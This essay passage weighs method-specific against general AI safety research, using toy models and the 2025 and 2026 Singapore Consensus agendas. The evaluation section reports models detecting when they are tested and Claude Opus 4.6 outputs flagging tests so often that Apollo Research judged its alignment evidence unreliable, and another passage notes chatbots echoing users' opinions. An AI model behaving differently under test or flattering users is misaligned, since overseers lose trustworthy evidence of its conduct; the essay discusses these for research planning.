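Invented numbers help to show how much depends on each assumption. Suppose a project on present methods is worth 10 if those methods last and 2 if new ones replace them, while a more general project is worth 5 either way. If $p$ is the chance that present methods last, the two are equally good when

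$$10p + 2(1-p) = 5, \qquad p = \frac{3}{8} = 37.5\%$$

Method-specific work is therefore the better choice if the chance of replacement is below 62.5 per cent. For other numbers, let $s$ be the value of method-specific work if methods last, $r$ its value if they do not, and $g$ the value of general work. Method-specific work is then better if the chance that methods last is above $(g-r)/(s-r)$.

The break-even chance depends on how much value method-specific work keeps after a replacement and on how valuable general work is. If method-specific work keeps 4 of its 10 units, the break-even chance falls from 37.5 to about 17 per cent. If it keeps nothing, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Raising only the value of general work, from 5 to 8, increases the chance from 37.5 to 75 per cent. People who argue about whether deep learning will last may really disagree about how useful general work is.

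So far the example treats one project. A whole field can divide its effort, and extra people on the same problem usually add less than the first few did. Suppose the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort, so that four times the effort gives twice the value. If a share $x$ goes to method-specific work, the total value is

$$V = (2+8p)\sqrt{x} + 5\sqrt{1-x}$$

which is largest when

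$$x = \frac{(2+8p)^2}{(2+8p)^2+25}$$

| Chance that methods last | Average value of one specific project | Better single project | Best share of effort for specific work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | General | 24% |
| 20% | 3.6 | General | 34% |
| 37.5% | 5.0 | Equal | 50% |
| 60% | 6.8 | Specific | 65% |
| 90% | 9.2 | Specific | 77% |

Even someone certain that present methods will last should leave a fifth of the effort for general work. If the chance that they will last is between 10 and 90 per cent, splitting effort evenly between general work and work on present methods loses at most about 4 per cent of the value of the ideal division. With these numbers, a field would gain little from a more precise forecast of when its methods will change.

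Where researchers already work matters more to priorities than how young AI is. Suppose present methods have a 60 per cent chance of lasting, so the ideal share of the field doing work specific to them is 65 per cent, but 90 per cent already does it. One more researcher would then add about 2.2 times as much by choosing general work instead. The imbalance itself supports a move towards foundations. Published papers suggest that attention in computer science has narrowed, but nobody has measured how safety research divides between specific and general work.

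The choice between method-specific and general work depends on when new methods replace present ones, as well as on how likely they are to do so. Suppose specific work does 1 unit of good a year while present methods last and 0.2 a year afterwards, and general work does 0.5 a year throughout. Over ten years, specific work does 10 units of good if present methods last the whole time and 2 if they are replaced immediately, while general work does 5, as in the first example. If new methods take over after $T$ years, specific work does $2 + 0.8T$ units, which exceeds 5 once $T$ is more than 3.75. Specific work is therefore the better choice in this example if new methods will take at least four years to arrive, even if they are certain to arrive within ten.

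This way of counting suits harms that happen every year, but not Ord's and Christiano's main worry, which is how AI behaves when it first becomes powerful enough to escape human control. Only the methods in use at that point matter to that worry. At the constant rate, the chance that deep learning still leads falls to 37.5 per cent after about 23 years. With the example's numbers, specific work would be the better choice if AI reaches that point before about 2049, and general work if it does so later.

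### How two international agendas divide the work

Researchers from companies, universities and governments have met in Singapore twice to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) came from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025. It groups the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It adds a fourth area, helping society to withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

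Neither agenda gives its areas percentages or weights, and Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to rank the goals. The agendas list worthwhile problems, but a funder would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

Casper and Mindermann do not say how long they expect present methods to last. Both agendas define their subject as general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, so the subject would still apply if methods changed. But many of the proposed projects depend on present methods, including cleaning pretraining text, keeping written reasoning honest, and stopping people from retraining published models for harmful purposes. These projects make sense if today's way of building models lasts at least a few years.

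The 2026 edition also focuses more on current products. It has new sections on AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It drops the separate sections on the science of measurement and on editing models, and it covers safety guaranteed by design only within a short passage on verification. Casper and Mindermann say that work on testing for dangerous abilities may be critical within several months, which leaves little time to develop new foundations.

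The agendas assess how mature safety research is. Casper and Mindermann call AI evaluation an "immature field" but describe the science of protecting children from AI-made abuse images as comparatively mature. They think the main obstacle to protecting children is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

Tegmark and colleagues also write that nobody can reasonably expect new systems in emerging technical fields always to behave as intended, so people must monitor them and fix problems as they appear. A young field may need better foundations, but it also needs good ways to manage systems built without them.

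### What would survive a change of methods

Safety work can become obsolete because developers adopt a new design of neural network or because they abandon neural networks altogether. The following is a rough judgement of how several kinds of work would fare:

| Kind of work | If a new network design replaces the transformer | If something else replaces neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Survives | Survives |
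| Specifying goals | Survives | Survives, but ways of teaching the goals may not |
| Evaluation design | Principles survive, many tests expire | Principles survive, many tests expire |
| Formal guarantees | Proofs about surrounding software survive | Proofs about surrounding software survive |
| Theory of deep learning | Mostly survives | Mostly loses its use |
| Interpretability of particular networks | Some techniques survive, findings do not | Mostly loses its use |

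Of the research priorities, incident reporting would best survive a change in AI methods, because a report describes what went wrong and whom it harmed, whatever kind of system was involved. Casper and Mindermann compare it to rival aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. Air accident investigators did not have to start over when jets replaced propellers. Reports that record only details specific to language models would become outdated sooner, and no reporting system helps if companies don't report their incidents.

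Specifying goals means working out what people want a system to do. People will disagree about this however the system is built, and a system that follows an instruction too literally can cause harm whether it learned the instruction or a programmer wrote it. The techniques for specifying goals are more likely to change than the problem. Developers now publish long written descriptions of how their models should behave, an approach that only works if the models can interpret ordinary language. Tegmark and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained on human approval can learn to echo its users' opinions.

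Evaluation research seems likely to stay useful if AI designs change, because testers often don't need to know how a system works internally. For example, an "uplift study" compares people who have an AI's help with people who don't, so it would work for any kind of AI. But tests can become less useful even when AI methods stay the same. Developers train models to do well on popular tests until the scores provide little information, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. When the safety lab Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, its outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment. Improvements to existing kinds of AI may therefore make an evaluation obsolete sooner than a switch to a new kind would.

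It is harder to judge whether formal guarantees would stay useful as AI changes. A mathematical proof remains true, but people may stop using the system it describes. Proofs about the software that confines an AI could still hold however the AI inside changes. Proofs about how a network will behave apply only to that network, and Tegmark and colleagues judge that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of leading models. AI's rapid progress in mathematics could make proofs much easier to produce, but researchers will still have to decide what to prove, because a program can perfectly meet a specification that is wrong.

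Findings about one network's neurons are the least durable, and may not even apply to the next version of the same model. Techniques last longer. For example, researchers can switch off part of any network and see what changes. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues thought interpretability offered a unique way to assess what happens inside a model, and hoped researchers would use it to check other safety methods. A year later, Casper and Mindermann found it unclear how much practical value interpretability had beyond simpler techniques.

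Interpretability may be a real example of work worth 10 now and 2 after a change, but low durability is still a poor reason to drop it. If models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, examining their internals may become one of the few ways to find out how they would otherwise behave. Developers already use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests.

Filtering training data is another disputed case. Casper and Mindermann cite a study in which removing text about biological hazards before pretraining made a model more than ten times as resistant to later retraining on that subject as methods applied after pretraining did. Filtering is useless for an AI that does not learn from large collections of text. But it does not depend on the transformer, and it protects models that people have already downloaded, which researchers cannot recall whatever they discover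 later.

### Harm from systems already in use

An argument based only on future methods leaves out the people AI is harming now. Casper and Mindermann cite a 2026 UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. A safeguard that prevented such abuse would be worth having even if it soon became obsolete.

Preventing some of this harm requires no new research. Casper and Mindermann judge that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established techniques, such as testing a model by attacking it before release. Researchers had predicted some of the problems years earlier, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act. In such cases, funding for foundational research and for new method-specific research may both do less good than rules that make companies use existing techniques.

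Working on present systems also gives researchers experience that helps later. People learn to respond to AI-assisted cyberattacks by responding to them, and Casper and Mindermann want them to gain that experience before the attacks get worse. This weakens the assumption that work on current systems loses most of its value when the methods change, because the people who built the tools will know more about how safeguards fail, even though the tools themselves may become useless.

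### If AI does more of the research

AI-driven research could bring new methods much sooner. If the rate of replacement rose tenfold, the chance that deep learning would still lead in 2038 would fall from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But faster research would probably bring transformative AI sooner too. If Ord's median date moved from 12 years away to 1.2 years away, the chance of deep learning lasting until then would return to 60 per cent. The choice between work specific to deep learning and more general work depends on whether a replacement or transformative AI arrives first, so speeding up both equally would not change that choice.

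People would have less time to prepare. A foundation that needs ten years of human work would come too late, and a doctoral student starting now might not finish before the critical period. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord wrote that if transformative AI arrived by 2028, the most likely story would be that a reckless company had set off self-improving AI. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he considers AI self-improvement uniquely dangerous but thinks it might not work, and he expects transformative AI in about a decade.

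AI might also do the foundational research itself. Ord's argument about nearsightedness would then favour waiting, since a problem that takes people ten years today might take AI systems a few weeks. But it would be hard to know whether to trust the answer. Casper and Mindermann report that companies already use AI to evaluate and oversee other AI, and that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. They want companies to measure whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capabilities work.

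Some results are much easier to check than others. A proof checker can verify a theorem whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, but no such program can confirm that an evaluation measures honesty or that a written goal is what people want. Researchers have more reason to start early on evaluation and on specifying goals than on proofs, because they will need sound judgement in those two areas before they can safely hand the rest of the research to AI.
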